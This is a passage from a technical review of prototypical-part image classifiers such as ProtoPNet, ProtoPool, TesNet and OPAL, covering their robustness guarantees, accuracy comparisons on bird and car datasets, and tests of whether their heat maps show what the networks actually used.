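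The guarantee is weak. The product (1+δ)(2−δ) approaches 2 at both ends of the range of δ and reaches 2.25 in the middle. With ten prototypes per class, Δ is therefore between 6.9 and 8.1, and the guarantee covers only images whose two highest logits differ by at least 13.9 to 16.2, depending on δ.

The woodpecker photograph can test the guarantee if we use the finished network's logits as a stand-in for those before projection and assume that the red-cockaded woodpecker was the runner-up. The difference of 15.85 lies inside the range, but it includes the refitted weights, and the theorem assumes weights of exactly 1. Dividing each total by the average of its three printed weights reduces the difference to about 13, just short of the minimum. The guarantee therefore probably would not cover this photograph, even though the network classified it with odds of millions to one. It cannot cover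 closer calls. In the early version, for example, the network mistook a Wilson's warbler for a prothonotary warbler by 18.698 points to 15.979, and it correctly identified a common tern with a total very close to that of the black tern.

The theorem assumes weights of 0 for other classes, while the first stage uses −0.5. This mismatch does not matter because, as the algebra above implies, both settings always rank the species in the same order. A prediction that is safe under one is therefore safe under the other, though the required difference in first-stage logits is 1.5 times as large.

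The bound is also much looser than its assumptions require. As δ approaches zero, so does the allowed movement of the prototypes, but the theorem's bound on the loss is still 6.9 points. This is because the proof assumes that the numerator and denominator of the score can take their worst values independently. In fact, both depend on the same distance, and the score falls steadily as that distance grows, so a prototype of the correct class can lose at most log(1+δ). For δ = 0.1, this comes to less than one point for all ten prototypes combined, and a similar calculation limits the gain of any other class to about one point. A difference of two points between the two highest logits would then be enough, whereas the theorem requires 14.7.

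With δ at 0.1, this better bound applies only if projection moves a prototype by no more than 5 per cent of its distance to the nearest patch of the image, so the limit is strictest for the images that match best. If the woodpecker's head had been as close to its prototype before projection as it was afterwards, the prototype could have moved by only about 0.002.

Chen and colleagues rely on the cluster cost to keep the moves short. It helps only in part, because it pulls only the prototype closest to each photograph, so a prototype that is never the closest isn't pulled at all. The decoder network of Li and colleagues had a separate term, R₁, to draw each prototype towards some training image, but ProtoPNet's objective has no such term. The theorem thus gives a reason to expect little change when prototypes already lie very near real patches, but it can't establish that they do. The measured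 accuracies are better evidence, because they come from networks that had already been through projection.

### Drawing the prototype

After projection, each prototype is the latent patch at a known grid position in a known photograph. To choose the pixels to display, the method runs that photograph through the network again, enlarges the prototype's similarity map by interpolating between its 49 scores (upsampling), and draws a rectangle around the top 5 per cent of the values. The part of the photograph inside the rectangle is the prototype's picture. For a new photograph, the enlarged map serves as a heat map, and a box marks the region that matched.

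This rule determines much of what a viewer sees. The enlarged map has 50,176 values, but only 49 come from the network, and the rest are interpolated. The top 5 per cent is always about 2,500 pixels, or roughly two and a half grid cells, so the rectangle can never be smaller than that, however precisely the network has located a feature. If the high values fall in two places, such as the head and the tail, the rectangle also covers everything between them.

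The threshold is also relative to each map. Even a prototype that matches nothing well has a top 5 per cent, so the box looks as definite for a score of 1.9 as for one of 6.5. Readers therefore need to check the scores as well as the boxes. Other researchers have since tested the separate question of whether the pixels in the box are the ones that produced the score.

Chen and colleagues checked each prototype by finding the patches closest to it in the training and test photographs. For one prototype, these were all heads of black-footed albatrosses. For another, they were the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and for a third, the feet of gulls. The researchers report that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same part and mostly come from the prototype's own species.

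Some of the exceptions were prototypes that represented the background. In the early version, the green surroundings of a downy woodpecker lay close to those of a bay-breasted warbler and a ruby-throated hummingbird. Green foliage makes a seabird unlikely, but many woodland species share it, so it can mislead the network. The nearest patches to such prototypes usually come from a mixture of species, and the team uses this to detect and remove them automatically. In other mixed cases, the birds do resemble each other. For instance, the wing of a yellow-bellied flycatcher was closest to wing prototypes of two vireos and an Acadian flycatcher.

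### Accuracy in 2019

The team compared each ProtoPNet with a network that had the same encoder but no prototype layer, trained on the same enlarged set of cropped photographs. The figures are the percentages of CUB test photographs that each network classified correctly, averaged over three runs.

| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Plain network | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 | +1.5 |
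| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 | −2.1 |

Chen and colleagues call these results comparable, with a loss of at most 3.5 points. The standard deviation between runs was 0.4 points or less, so most of the differences, both gains and losses, are too large to be due to chance. Prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest encoders and lowered it for the others. Accuracy ranges from 74.6 to 82.3 per cent for the plain networks but only from 76.1 to 80.2 for the prototype networks, so a better encoder improved accuracy less with a prototype layer. Of the twelve networks, the best one with prototypes is 2.1 points less accurate than the best one without.

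To raise accuracy, the team added up the logits of several ProtoPNets with different encoders. A combination of three, built on VGG-19, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, reached 84.8 per cent on cropped photographs, 4.6 points more than the best of the three alone. The sum still has the form of a score sheet, with 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. The result is close to the 85.1 per cent of B-CNN, a strong classifier without interpretable parts that also had the bounding boxes. The comparison somewhat favours ProtoPNet, because combining networks usually helps ordinary classifiers too, and the plain networks in the table were tested individually.

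Cropping the photographs also raises accuracy considerably, but it requires a person or another program to locate the bird first. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets scored 72.7 per cent with VGG-19, 74.4 with DenseNet-121 and 75.7 with DenseNet-161, between four and six points below their results on cropped ones. The three combined reached 80.8 per cent. MA-CNN, a network that finds and attends to parts of the bird but doesn't compare them with prototypes, scored 86.5 per cent on full photographs. All the ProtoPNet figures may be slightly too high, because the training procedure tracked accuracy on the test photographs rather than on a separate validation set.

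Results on Stanford Cars followed the same pattern. Single ProtoPNets were within three percentage points of the same networks without prototypes. A combination of three reached 91.4 per cent accuracy, about the same as B-CNN (91.3) and slightly below MA-CNN (92.8).

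## What have later prototypical-part networks changed?

ProtoPNet gives each bird species ten prototypes of its own, measures Euclidean distance to them, and adds up weighted similarity scores. Most of its successors keep the sequence of encoder, prototypes and interpretable last step, but change one part of it. Some are designed to use fewer prototypes or give shorter explanations, others to improve accuracy, and several to keep the prototypes of a class from all representing the same body part, such as the wing.

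### Sharing prototypes between classes

In ProtoPNet, two species with the same red belly each need their own red-belly prototype. ProtoPShare merges such duplicates, so that one prototype can serve several classes. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* compares published results, including those of a ProtoPShare with 600 prototypes for CUB instead of 2,000. With a DenseNet-161 encoder, it classified 76.45 per cent of the cropped test photographs correctly, almost four percentage points less than ProtoPNet with the same encoder.

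ProtoPool starts with a shared pool of prototypes and learns which classes use which ones. This assignment is differentiable, so gradient descent can train it along with the rest of the network. With a ResNet-152 encoder and only 202 prototypes for 200 species, ProtoPool reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on cropped photographs, 3.5 points more than ProtoPNet with the same encoder.

ProtoPool also changes the score. ProtoPNet passes on a prototype's best match in the grid, whereas ProtoPool, as Soria, Grastien and colleagues write it in *Beyond L2* (2026), subtracts the average match:

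a = max over positions of the similarity − mean over positions of the similarity.

A foliage prototype that scores 4 at all 49 positions therefore contributes nothing, while a beak prototype that scores 4 at one position and 0 elsewhere keeps a score of 3.92. Sharing prototypes among species does weaken the explanation, because a prototype's picture may show a different species from the one it supports.

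### A decision tree in place of the sum

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a soft decision tree that has one prototype at each fork. An image goes mostly down one branch if it matches the prototype strongly and mostly down the other if it matches weakly. Each path ends in a set of class probabilities, which are weighted by how strongly the image is routed there. A reader can follow the main path as a series of questions about parts.

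*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* counts the scores and weights a reader would have to look at. The evidence for one class takes 20 numbers in ProtoPNet and 18 in ProtoTree, and including the evidence against it raises the totals to 4,000 and 404. But a path through a tree also contains "no" answers, so ProtoTree brings back the reasoning by elimination that Chen and colleagues had tried to suppress in ProtoPNet's last layer.

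### Angles, movable pieces and fixed axes

TesNet compares vectors by cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between them. It also pushes the prototypes of each class towards being perpendicular to one another, so that they span a subspace for that class, and keeps the subspaces of different classes apart. With a DenseNet-121, it reached 84.8 per cent accuracy on cropped photographs, compared with 80.2 per cent for ProtoPNet.

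Deformable ProtoPNet builds each prototype from several smaller pieces that can shift relative to one another, so the prototype can still match when the pose changes. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, list its accuracy as 86.4 per cent on full photographs with a ResNet-50. ST-ProtoPNet learns one set of prototypes close to the boundary between classes and another far from it, and reached 86.1 per cent on cropped photographs with a DenseNet-161. Other networks, such as MGProto, represent each prototype as a probability distribution instead of a single point.

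*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) fixes the prototypes before training begins. With C classes and m prototypes per class, the latent space has C·m dimensions, and each prototype is a different coordinate axis. The prototypes are therefore perpendicular to one another, and training changes only the encoder.

The encoder produces a grid with one channel per prototype. At each position a softmax makes the values of all channels sum to 1, so no two prototypes can both take more than half of the same position. The network keeps the highest value in each channel, scales the resulting list z to length 1, and compares it with an anchor for each class:

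a_c = (1/√m) × (sum of the m prototypes of class c), with ‖z − a_c‖² = 2 − 2 z·a_c.

The nearest anchor determines the class. If a class has three prototypes, z·a_c is 0.58 when all the evidence falls on one of them and 1 when it is spread equally across all three. This favors using every prototype.

Carretero and colleagues argue that competition between channels makes the prototypes specialise in different parts. The formulas alone do not guarantee this, because z would still equal the anchor exactly if the three prototypes of a class were copies of one another, each taking a third of every position. The team reports that the prototypes lined up with distinct parts in the images it inspected. OPAL trains in one stage with cross-entropy as its only objective. Carretero and colleagues report that it was more accurate than plain networks with the same encoders, and that it led the interpretable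 models on most of five benchmarks.

### One attention head per prototype

In *Diverse by Design*, Lin and Wright (2026) found that five of ProtoPNet's ten prototypes for the American goldfinch fell on the background, and others on nearly identical parts of the wing. Their network, DAPL, adds a self-attention layer after a DenseNet-161. Self-attention recomputes each position of the grid as a weighted mixture of all positions, and several "heads" do this in parallel, each with its own weights. DAPL has ten heads and ten prototypes per species, and it compares the output of head 3, for example, only with the third prototype of each species. Because heads tend to detect different patterns, the prototypes should too. A penalty applies when one head's prototype matches better than it should relative to the other heads' prototypes, and an optional second penalty uses masks of the bird to discourage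 matches on the background.

Lin and Wright measure the result with two scores, coverage and diversity, based on CUB's annotations of 15 body parts. A prototype covers a part if its active region overlaps at least 20 per cent of that part. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that cover at least one part with the share of parts that at least one prototype covers. Diversity is 1 minus the average of two quantities, the overlap between prototypes on the same part and the unevenness of the prototypes' distribution across parts.

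| Network | Diversity | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPL with bird masks | 0.427 | 0.596 | 81.69 |
| DAPL | 0.277 | 0.589 | 81.57 |
| PixPNet | 0.450 | 0.250 | 76.68 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.152 | 0.443 | 76.13 |
| ProtoPShare | 0.184 | 0.594 | 74.40 |

The masks hardly affect accuracy but raise Diversity by half. Some background seems to help accuracy, which peaked at 82.02 per cent when the penalty allowed a moderate amount.

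The two scores should be interpreted with care because large regions raise them. If every prototype were active over the whole photograph, each would cover every part, so Coverage would be 1. The prototypes would overlap completely but be perfectly evenly distributed, which gives a Diversity of 0.5. This network would be useless, yet it would beat all five in the table on both scores. PixPNet's low Coverage may be partly due to the same effect, since it limits each prototype to a small patch.

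### Transformers and frozen encoders

A vision transformer cuts an image into small patches and uses self-attention throughout, so every patch's vector can depend on the whole image from the first layer on. ProtoPFormer attaches prototypes to both the global and the local information in such an encoder, and reached 84.85 per cent accuracy on full photographs with DeiT-S, a small transformer. ProtoViT also brings part prototypes to vision transformers, and *ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) lists ProtoViT's accuracy as 85.4 per cent.

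Janusz and colleagues take an already trained network, leave its encoder unchanged, and learn a codebook, a list of prototype vectors, or codes, that all classes share. The codebook usually has ten times as many codes as there are classes. The first stage uses no class labels. It assigns each latent patch to the code with the highest cosine similarity and moves that code closer to the patch. In the second stage, the codes stay fixed. A softmax divides each position among the codes, the network keeps each code's highest share across positions, and it learns non-negative weights from codes to classes.

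ProtoQuant scored 82.5 per cent on CUB with a ResNet-50, 85.21 with DeiT-S and 87.92 with ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more recent convolutional network. On a benchmark that alters parts of the test images, its accuracy fell by 1.73 points with ConvNeXt-Tiny and 0.35 with DeiT-S, compared with 8.2 for ProtoPNet. Janusz and colleagues credit much of this stability to the frozen encoder, which already filtered out most background noise.

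The non-parametric part prototypes of Zhu and colleagues (2025) also summarize the encoder's features and are not trainable parameters. In *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026) apply a similar idea to endoscopy. They cluster the patch vectors of a frozen transformer into 5 to 15 prototypes per class and express the result as rules, such as "similarity to abnormal tissue is high". With an encoder trained on endoscopic images, the rules came within a few points of ordinary classifiers that used the same vectors.

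### Which networks still project

Willard and colleagues note that almost all variants of ProtoPNet project their prototypes onto training patches, both during training and at the end. ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, ProtoTree, TesNet, Deformable ProtoPNet and ST-ProtoPNet all do, and Janusz and colleagues also count ProtoViT's prototypes as grounded in training images. ProtoPFormer and PIP-Net do not project their prototypes. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that designers who omit projection usually do so because it lowers accuracy. ProtoConcepts treats each prototype as a ball in latent space and displays several of the patches inside it.

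OPAL's prototypes are axes chosen in advance, so it has nothing to project. Its explanations mark the position in the new image where each channel peaked. ProtoQuant has no projection stage, although Janusz and colleagues describe its prototypes as grounded. Its first stage minimises the squared distance between a code and the latent patches assigned to it. The average of those patches minimises this distance, so a code lies among real patches but will rarely coincide with one. DAPL keeps ProtoPNet's training objective, but Lin and Wright do not mention projection when describing the method.

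### How to read the accuracy figures

The table collects results on CUB from *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Willard and colleagues, Janusz and colleagues, and Lin and Wright. A dash means the published results table does not indicate whether the photographs were cropped. Most of the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet. Three entries instead used iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of plants and animals.

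| Network | Encoder | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | DenseNet-121 | cropped | 80.2 |
| ProtoPShare | DenseNet-161 | cropped | 76.45 |
| ProtoPool | ResNet-152 | cropped | 81.5 |
| ProtoTree | DenseNet-121 | cropped | 73.2 |
| ProtoTree | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | full | 82.2 |
| TesNet | DenseNet-121 | cropped | 84.8 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | cropped | 86.1 |
| ST-ProtoPNet | DenseNet-161 | full | 80.6 |
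| Deformable ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | full | 86.4 |
| ProtoPFormer | DeiT-S | full | 84.85 |
| ProtoViT | vision transformer | – | 85.4 |
| ProtoPNeXt | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | full | 86.4 |
| ProtoQuant | ResNet-50 | – | 82.5 |
| ProtoQuant | ConvNeXt-Tiny | – | 87.92 |
| DAPL | DenseNet-161 | – | 81.69 |

The rows can't be read as a ranking because the results differ in cropping, encoder and pretraining. ST-ProtoPNet scores 5.5 points lower on uncropped photographs, more than the gap between most of the methods. ProtoTree scores nine points higher with a different encoder and pretraining, even though its photographs are then uncropped. DAPL's figures probably come from full photographs, because the ProtoPNet that Lin and Wright trained for comparison scored 76.13 per cent, close to the 75.7 per cent that Chen and colleagues reported for full photographs with the same encoder.

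A fairer comparison is with a plain network that uses the same encoder. ProtoQuant's accuracy is 0.5 points below a plain ConvNeXt-Tiny and 2.0 below a plain ResNet-50, so most of the 5.4-point difference between its two rows comes from the encoder. The plain networks' accuracy also varies between papers. Janusz and colleagues report 84.5 per cent for a plain ResNet-50, while Willard and colleagues report 78.7.

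Many of the published scores are also somewhat too high. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* reports that the released code for ProtoPNet, and for every extension the paper examined, uses no validation set. A validation set is a group of images held back for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training. Without one, researchers make these choices on the test images, so the final score partly reflects how well the choices happen to suit those images.

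### What tuning alone can achieve

Results from ProtoPNeXt, a framework in which Willard and colleagues rebuilt several of these networks from interchangeable parts, give an estimate of the size of this error. They held back a tenth of the training photographs for validation. For each of six encoders, the network that did best on the test set scored between 0.2 and 2.1 percentage points higher on that set than the network they would have chosen by validation. With the ResNet-50, the best network scored 87.0 per cent and the one chosen by validation scored 86.4 per cent.

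Willard and colleagues mainly wanted to find out which inventions had raised accuracy. Earlier teams had rarely tuned their settings systematically, so a new method could look better simply because someone had tuned it more carefully. The study compared three versions of ProtoPNet: one with the original distance, one with cosine similarity, and one with both cosine similarity and deformable prototypes. Each version was allowed the same three days on four graphics processors for every encoder. An automatic search used the results of earlier runs to choose the next settings.

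Cosine similarity accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. With every encoder, the first network the search tried with cosine similarity was more accurate than the best one it found with the original distance. Deformable prototypes added little and sometimes lowered accuracy. With the ResNet-50, networks chosen by validation scored 86.4 per cent with rigid prototypes and 85.5 per cent with deformable ones. Willard and colleagues conclude that much of the success of TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet may come from the similarity measure they share. They add that deformable prototypes have more settings to tune, so a larger search budget might have favoured them.

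The encoder's pretraining also mattered. The 86.4 per cent came from the only encoder trained on iNaturalist, whose many wildlife images give a bird classifier an advantage. None of the five encoders trained on ImageNet exceeded 80.7 per cent.

In a second search, the team optimised both accuracy and a prototype score. The score averages three measures: how few prototypes the network uses, how consistently each prototype matches the same body part, and how stable the match is under noise. For the ResNet-50, this score rose from 67.6 to 81.4 out of 100, while accuracy fell only from 86.4 to 86.2 per cent. The resulting network had 253 prototypes instead of ProtoPNet's 2,000.

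### How many matches does a complete explanation need?

Even a network with good prototypes usually shows only its few best matches. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) asked whether those matches are enough to determine the prediction. Their example is a small network that uses five prototypes to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins.

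| Prototype | Score | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Emperor neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back, white belly | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Royal crest | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The royal penguin wins by 115 points to 47, and the display shows the best match, the royal beak. Another image could have the same score for the royal beak, and the royal beak could still be its best match, but it could also score 6 for the emperor beak and 7 for the neck patch. The emperor penguin would then win by 137 to 115. The same explanation fits both images, so it does not explain why the first one was classified as a royal penguin.

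An abductive explanation is a set of facts about an image such that every image sharing those facts receives the same class. In the simplest method, the facts are the k highest prototype scores, so every other score must lie between 0 and the lowest score in the set. For each rival class, the method assumes the worst case by giving each remaining prototype the highest allowed score if it favours the rival, and 0 otherwise. If the predicted class still scores higher than every rival, the set guarantees the prediction. If not, the method adds the next highest score and checks again.

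In the penguin example, two scores are enough to guarantee that the royal penguin wins. Once the neck patch's score of 3 is in the set, the other three scores cannot exceed 3. Even in the worst case, where the emperor beak and the black back both score 3 and the royal crest scores 0, the royal penguin wins by 95 to 81.

Real networks need far more prototypes: for a ProtoPNet with 84 per cent accuracy on CUB, a sufficient set contained 239 on average, with 217 for correct predictions and 352 for incorrect ones. The average was 25 on Stanford Cars and 9 on MNIST. Of the seven datasets that Soria and colleagues tested, only MNIST needed fewer than ten, so they regard nearly all of ProtoPNet's usual explanations as misleading. They concede that sets this large are hardly readable, and treat this as a finding about the networks.

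These sets may be larger than necessary, because the worst case assumes that every remaining prototype takes its least favourable score at once, which may not be possible for any image. Soria and colleagues developed two methods that use the geometry of the latent space to narrow the range of possible scores. Both collect distances between individual latent patches and individual prototypes. The first method applies the triangle inequality. If a patch is 0.1 from one prototype, and that prototype is 0.9 from a second, then the patch must be between 0.8 and 1.0 from the second. This limits the possible scores without listing them. The second method treats each known distance as the radius of a sphere around a prototype. The patch must lie where the spheres meet, and a smaller sphere around that intersection limits its distance to all other prototypes.

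On CUB, the triangle method needed 671 patch-prototype pairs for a correct prediction, but all 98,000 for a wrong one. The simpler method's 217 prototypes correspond to about 10,600 pairs, because each score also implies a limit on how closely that prototype matches at each of the 49 positions. The sphere method did not finish within two days on the datasets with larger images.

In *Beyond L2*, Soria and colleagues extended these methods to other kinds of prototype network. Cosine similarity needs a different inequality, because the usual cosine distance does not obey the triangle inequality, but the angle between two vectors does. The method that adds the highest scores one by one works for any similarity measure, and gave these average set sizes on CUB:

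| Network | Accuracy | Prototypes in a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 83.9 | 314 |
| ProtoPNet with Gaussian prototypes | 81.4 | 95 |
| ProtoPool | 82.5 | 67 |
| TesNet | 86.8 | 58 |
| PIP-Net | 82.7 | 18 |

The variation around these averages is wide; TesNet's 58 has a standard deviation of 156. ProtoPool's 67 is close to TesNet's average, but it is 30 per cent of ProtoPool's small pool of prototypes, compared with 3 per cent for TesNet. PIP-Net needs the fewest prototypes because most of its weights are zero, none are negative, and no score can exceed 1, so the unlisted prototypes can do little to change a prediction.

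## Does the highlighted patch show what the network used?

Most prototypical-part networks draw their prototypes by upsampling, as ProtoPNet does. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues note in *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) that ProtoPShare, ProtoPool, TesNet and Deformable ProtoPNet share ProtoPNet's code, including this step. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) adds PIP-Net to the list. Upsampling treats the score in the top-left cell of the grid as a score for the top-left corner of the picture, but nothing in the training objective makes that true.

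### A cell in the grid and a place in the photograph

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* observes that ProtoPNet's designers gave no justification for the assumption, and that transposing the grid would break it. If the encoder ended by swapping the rows and columns of its 7 × 7 grid, the 49 latent patches would be the same vectors in a different order. ProtoPNet ignores position when it picks each prototype's highest score, so the highest scores and the predictions would stay the same, as they would under any other reordering. But the box for a woodpecker's head at the top right of the image would now appear at the bottom left.

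Ordinary convolutional layers can move information to a different part of the grid. Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Keep the Faith* with an example of two layers. Each has a 3 × 3 filter whose top-left weight is 1 and whose other weights are 0, so it copies values one position down and to the right. The second layer also skips every other position. If only the top-left pixel of a 3 × 3 image is lit, the two layers produce a 2 × 2 grid with only the bottom-right cell active. Upsampling would then highlight the bottom right of the image, which had no effect on that cell.

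The example is artificial, and trained encoders usually preserve the rough layout of a picture. The size of the receptive field is the more practical problem. According to *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, most encoders used in this work have an average receptive field of 100 per cent of the image at the layer where the comparison happens, so every latent patch depends on all of it. The smallest figure is about 70 per cent, for VGG-19. A box around the top 5 per cent of an upsampled map therefore leaves out most of the pixels that could have affected the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues point out that ProtoPNet's code calculates the receptive field but never uses the result.

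### Tracing the score back to the pixels

A pixel inside the receptive field may have a large influence on the score or almost none. A saliency map gives each pixel a number that estimates its influence on one chosen output of the network, here the highest score in a prototype's similarity map. Three saliency methods have been adapted to prototypes, and all of them use the encoder's layers and weights.

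Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, introduced Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP). It treats the similarity score as a quantity of "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. All of it first goes to the grid position with the highest score. PRP then divides it among the 128 numbers of the latent patch there. The share of number c is proportional to

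1 / ((z_c − p_c)² + ε),

where z is the latent patch, p the prototype and ε a small constant. The numbers on which patch and prototype agree most closely thus receive the most relevance. In the convolutional layers, each value passes its relevance on to the values that fed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions, until it reaches the pixels.

The formula assigns relevance to each number based only on how closely its values in the two vectors match. A number that is near zero in both vectors therefore receives as much relevance as one that is high in both and matches equally closely. In the photograph that supplied the prototype, all 128 numbers match exactly, so they receive equal shares.

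SmoothGrad computes the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, and averages it over several noisy copies of the image. Xu-Darme and colleagues used ten copies and multiplied the average by the pixel values. Without the noise, the method could not highlight a prototype in the photograph it came from, because the match there is perfect. The score is therefore at its maximum, where the gradient is zero for every pixel.

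Wolf and colleagues used Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. The players are the n pixels, and f(S) is the squared distance between the prototype and its nearest latent patch when only the pixels in the set S are visible and a baseline value replaces the rest. The contribution of pixel i is

ψᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ).

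This is the average change in distance when pixel i is revealed, over all possible orders of revealing the pixels. The contributions add up to the difference between the full image's distance and the baseline's (completeness). A pixel that never changes the distance gets zero (the "dummy" axiom). Wolf and colleagues define a faithful explanation as one that satisfies these and several related axioms, and show that upsampled maps violate both completeness and the dummy axiom.

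Calculating the Shapley values exactly would require 2⁵⁰¹⁷⁶ sets of pixels for a 224 × 224 photograph. The team's method, ProtoPFaith, approximates them with a version of the network whose layers pass on a mean and a variance instead of a single value. It also drops the logarithm from ProtoPNet's score, so the logits depend linearly on the squared distances. The axioms therefore hold exactly only for the ideal Shapley values, and the network being explained differs slightly from the original ProtoPNet.

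### Two tests for a map

A deletion curve shows how quickly a score falls as the pixels a map ranks highest are removed. Xu-Darme and colleagues coloured these pixels black in steps of 0.1 per cent of the image, up to 2 per cent, or about 1,000 pixels. After each step they divided the new score by the original score at the same grid position, then averaged these ratios. The further the average falls below 1, the more the score depended on the removed pixels. They stopped at 2 per cent because networks can behave erratically on images unlike those they were trained on.

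In the relevance ordering test, Gautam and colleagues began with an image of random pixels and gradually replaced them with pixels from a real photograph, starting with those the map ranked highest. A better map makes the prototype's score rise sooner. On 50 photographs of stop signs, the score rose faster with PRP's ranking than with the upsampled map's. Two prototypes scored highly even on the random image, which suggests they had learned nothing specific.

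Wolf and colleagues used a related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, on photographs of birds and dogs and on medical images. ProtoPFaith scored more than 1,000 times as high as upsampling in every experiment, across five encoders. The ratio may be this large mostly because the upsampled maps scored close to zero, so it is better evidence of which method scored higher than of how large the difference was.

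### Did the networks really look at the background?

Xu-Darme and colleagues ran the deletion test on ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, using CUB and Stanford Cars, with random maps as a baseline. Each cell below gives the average ratio for prototypes in their own training photographs, then for matching patches in test photographs. Lower ratios are better.

| Network and data | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad × input | Random |
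|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped CUB | 0.41 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.70 | 0.37 / 0.68 | 0.77 / 0.94 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped CUB | 0.39 / 0.71 | 0.31 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.66 | 0.77 / 0.93 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, Cars | 0.46 / 0.88 | 0.31 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.60 / 0.94 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full CUB | 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.91 / 0.82 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, Cars | 0.96 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.88 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.97 |

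Upsampling came last among the three real methods in every row. On cropped birds it was still far better than chance, so the grid preserves some of the photograph's layout. The bird also fills most of a cropped picture, so a map is less likely to miss it. With both networks, upsampling was only slightly better than a random map for the test patches on Stanford Cars.

ProtoPNet's ratios are lower for prototypes than for test patches, while ProtoTree's are mostly higher. The shapes of their score functions probably explain part of this. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score is steepest at a perfect match, and a squared distance of 0.01 halves it. ProtoTree's score, e to the power −d², is flat near a perfect match, and the same distance lowers it by 1 per cent. The ratios are therefore better for comparing maps of the same network than for comparing networks.

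The team also used the bird outlines included in CUB to check how often each method's highlighted patch missed the bird. They kept the 2 per cent of pixels that each map ranked highest, and counted a patch as irrelevant if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. The table gives the share of irrelevant patches, first for prototypes and then for test patches.

| Network | Upsampling | PRP | SmoothGrad × input |
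|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree, ResNet-50, full photographs | 35.4% / 51.9% | 0.5% / 0.5% | 8.7% / 14.5% |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet-50, cropped | 2.1% / 8.8% | 1.4% / 8.0% | 0.9% / 6.1% |
| ProtoPNet, VGG-19, cropped | 15.4% / 23.3% | 10.0% / 16.6% | 11.3% / 19.9% |

The upsampled pictures make it look as if ProtoTree based half of its matches on foliage and sky. In one example, the boxes suggest that it compared two tree branches, but the other maps show that the bird also contributed. The longer version of the work, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023), reports that only one prototype seemed to miss the bird with PRP.

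However, the criterion is lenient, because a patch of about 1,000 pixels passes if about 50 of them lie on the bird. PRP's 0.5 per cent therefore shows only that the pixels it ranked highest almost always included part of the bird, and ProtoTree could still have used the background. VGG-19 had a high share of irrelevant patches under all three methods, which suggests that ProtoPNet used the background more with that encoder. The two ProtoPNets trained on birds were fairly weak classifiers, at 72.5 and 75.1 per cent accuracy, and better ones might use the background less.

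### Artefacts that the heat maps hid

An imprecise map can also make a network look better than it is. Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. The resulting ProtoPNet recognised all stop signs that had the square and only 6.5 per cent of those without it, so it had learned to rely on the square. Yet none of the ten upsampled heat maps for the stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, though two seemed to cover part of it.

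Removing those two prototypes and refitting the last layer did not stop the network from relying on the square. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 21.6 per cent after the removal, but rose again to 88.8 per cent after the refitting. Accuracy on clean signs was 38.2 per cent both before and after refitting. The remaining eight prototypes must therefore have contained enough information about the square to replace the two that were removed.

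For a second network, only half of the training stop signs had the square. The heat maps again pointed to two prototypes, but the network still recognised every stop sign with a square after those two were removed. PRP's maps showed all ten prototypes responding to the square, some strongly and some weakly. For one prototype, PRP highlighted two separate areas that had contributed to its score, the square and the letters "ST".

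The third case was a backdoor, in which an attacker plants a hidden trigger in the training data. The team put the square on 15 per cent of the stop signs and labelled those as speed limits. The network then recognised only 1 per cent of stop signs with the square. According to the heat maps, a single speed-limit prototype was responsible, but removing it raised the figure only to 6.5 per cent, and refitting lowered the figure again to 2.5 per cent.

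Some artefacts occur naturally. In PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard photograph collection, 15 to 20 per cent of the horse pictures carry a photographer's watermark. The upsampled map for one horse prototype covered a lower corner that contained both grass and text, so a viewer could not tell which mattered, whereas PRP marked the text. The team then sorted training images automatically by their PRP maps, aiming to remove the contaminated ones. When half of the stop signs had a square, four of the five clustering methods designed for several maps per image separated the two groups with more than 99 per cent accuracy.

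### Changing only what lies outside the box

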